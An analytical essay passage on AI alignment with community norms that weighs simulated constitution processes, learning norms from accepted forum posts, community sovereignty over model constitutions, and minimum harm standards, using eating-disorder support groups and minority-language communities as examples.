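The evidence that the process can withstand hostile participants comes entirely from a simulation. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens who propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of 50 that decides on them. Half the committee's seats went to the model's developers, who were assumed to be honest. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed when up to 55% of the citizens were bad actors who proposed harmful provisions, when up to 80% were bad actors who flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and when up to 65% were bad actors who mixed the two tactics.

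Much of this resilience comes from the honest developers. When 55% of citizens are bad actors, a typical committee includes only about 14 bad actors. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors and developers held no more than a quarter of the seats, the typical constitution consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions. The developers therefore protect the process only if they are honest, and giving them more seats leaves citizens with less power.

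The simulation also gives every provision a fixed label, harmful or harmless, which committee members try to guess. In a real community, people often disagree about what counts as harmful. The support group's factions might all act in good faith and still consider each other's proposals dangerous, and the simulation offers no way to decide which faction should prevail.

### From acceptance to endorsement

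Learning from posts avoids consultations altogether, but it needs some justification for treating what a community accepts as what its model ought to do. The argument might go like this:

1. The community has left certain replies up and engaged with them.
2. Members prefer the kinds of replies that their community repeatedly accepts.
3. If members prefer these replies, they endorse them as the right way to behave and would agree to a model that writes them.
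4. A community's model should do what its members endorse.
5. The model should therefore write replies like the accepted ones.

Gerard and Volkova rely on the second premise, and their tests give it some support, since density matched members' votes more often than chance. They reject the third, writing that acceptance is not "normative endorsement or consent".

Members who have been driven out are a problem for the second premise. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members enjoy jokes about weight and 40 find them hurtful. If the jokes drive out 30 of those 40, support for them rises from 60% to 86% without anyone changing their mind. A model trained on later posts would learn that the jokes are normal. Older posts might include the objections, unless moderators or the departing members deleted them.

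Groups that promote eating disorders are a problem for the third and fourth premises. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that these groups also provide support, empathy and a sense of belonging to people who face stigma elsewhere. Someone may put up with the fasting tips for the company, so staying doesn't mean they endorse the tips. Others may sincerely endorse them, in which case the third premise holds, but the fourth would require a model that helps people starve themselves. Sincere endorsement is a poor justification for that, especially when the illness may be shaping what a member wants.

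#### Describing norms without approving of them

Researchers can reply that a model of a community's norms describes them without endorsing them, as a study of a harmful group does. Chu and colleagues built their models to study communities and help moderators find those at risk. They consider it impractical, and possibly unethical, to screen the members of such communities directly. A model that reproduced only a community's kinder posts would not serve these purposes.

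This is a good defence of building such models for research, but not of deploying them. The same model that helps a researcher study fasting tips can also write new ones for a teenager. Gerard and Volkova's position is also somewhat mixed, since they present their method as a practical way to align models with communities that lack other options, but say it should remain an analytical tool unless there is explicit governance, community consent and a way to seek redress.

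A support group could meet the consent condition by using the descriptive model to start a consultation. Moderators could show members a sample of the model's replies and ask which they would want a newcomer to read. Former members, if the group can reach them, may be best able to identify replies that drive people away.

### When a group's norms should yield

Even a norm that members have openly endorsed may conflict with standards from outside the group. The case for letting the group decide rests partly on its members knowing things that outsiders don't. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic. A model may translate a caste-related term correctly without detecting that it is dangerous in context.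 Safety rules set by outsiders can also cause harm, as in CIP's example of advising people on parole to see a therapist.

The other part of the case is about self-government. Mukherjee and Mathew want language communities to write their own constitutions for models. They draw on principles established by First Nations in Canada, which call for communities to own, control, access and possess data about themselves. On this view, it isn't enough for a developer to consult a community and then make the decision itself.

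Mukherjee and Mathew concede that an authoritarian government could use the same tools to enforce conformity in the name of culture. They reply that a single Western standard causes the kind of resentment that feeds authoritarianism. That may be true, but it does little to protect a dissident whose government has written the model's constitution. Their argument is stronger on dividing power between developers and communities than on dividing it between a community's leaders and its members.

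Common minimum standards are meant to protect those members, as well as outsiders who never had a say. Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, so a majority cannot vote them away. Models that learn from acceptance signals particularly need such limits because, as Gerard and Volkova acknowledge, the method itself does not correct harmful norms. Developers have to do that separately, by filtering the data or adding safety measures after training.

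The same few developers will often write the minimum, and if it grows to include tone, politeness and every kind of medical advice, communities will have little left to decide. A short list limited to serious harm, based on law or human rights and open to challenge, would avoid much of this problem. It would rule out coaching someone to starve but let the doctors' forum and the support group each keep its own rules on calorie figures.

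Limits imposed from outside a community are most justified when a norm harms people who did not agree to it or cannot easily leave. An adult who dislikes a forum's blunt humour can find another forum, but a patient usually can't choose a different hospital triage system, and a speaker of a minority language may have only one model that works well. Children and people in a medical crisis also need more protection, even in groups they joined voluntarily.

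Norms that make a model more cautious are usually, but not always, compatible with a common minimum. Suppose a member of the support group has diabetes, feels shaky, and asks how much sugar to take for low blood sugar. The rule against numbers could put that person in danger, so the model should give the figure and urge them to get help. The group could write this exception into the rule and ask members with diabetes to help word it.
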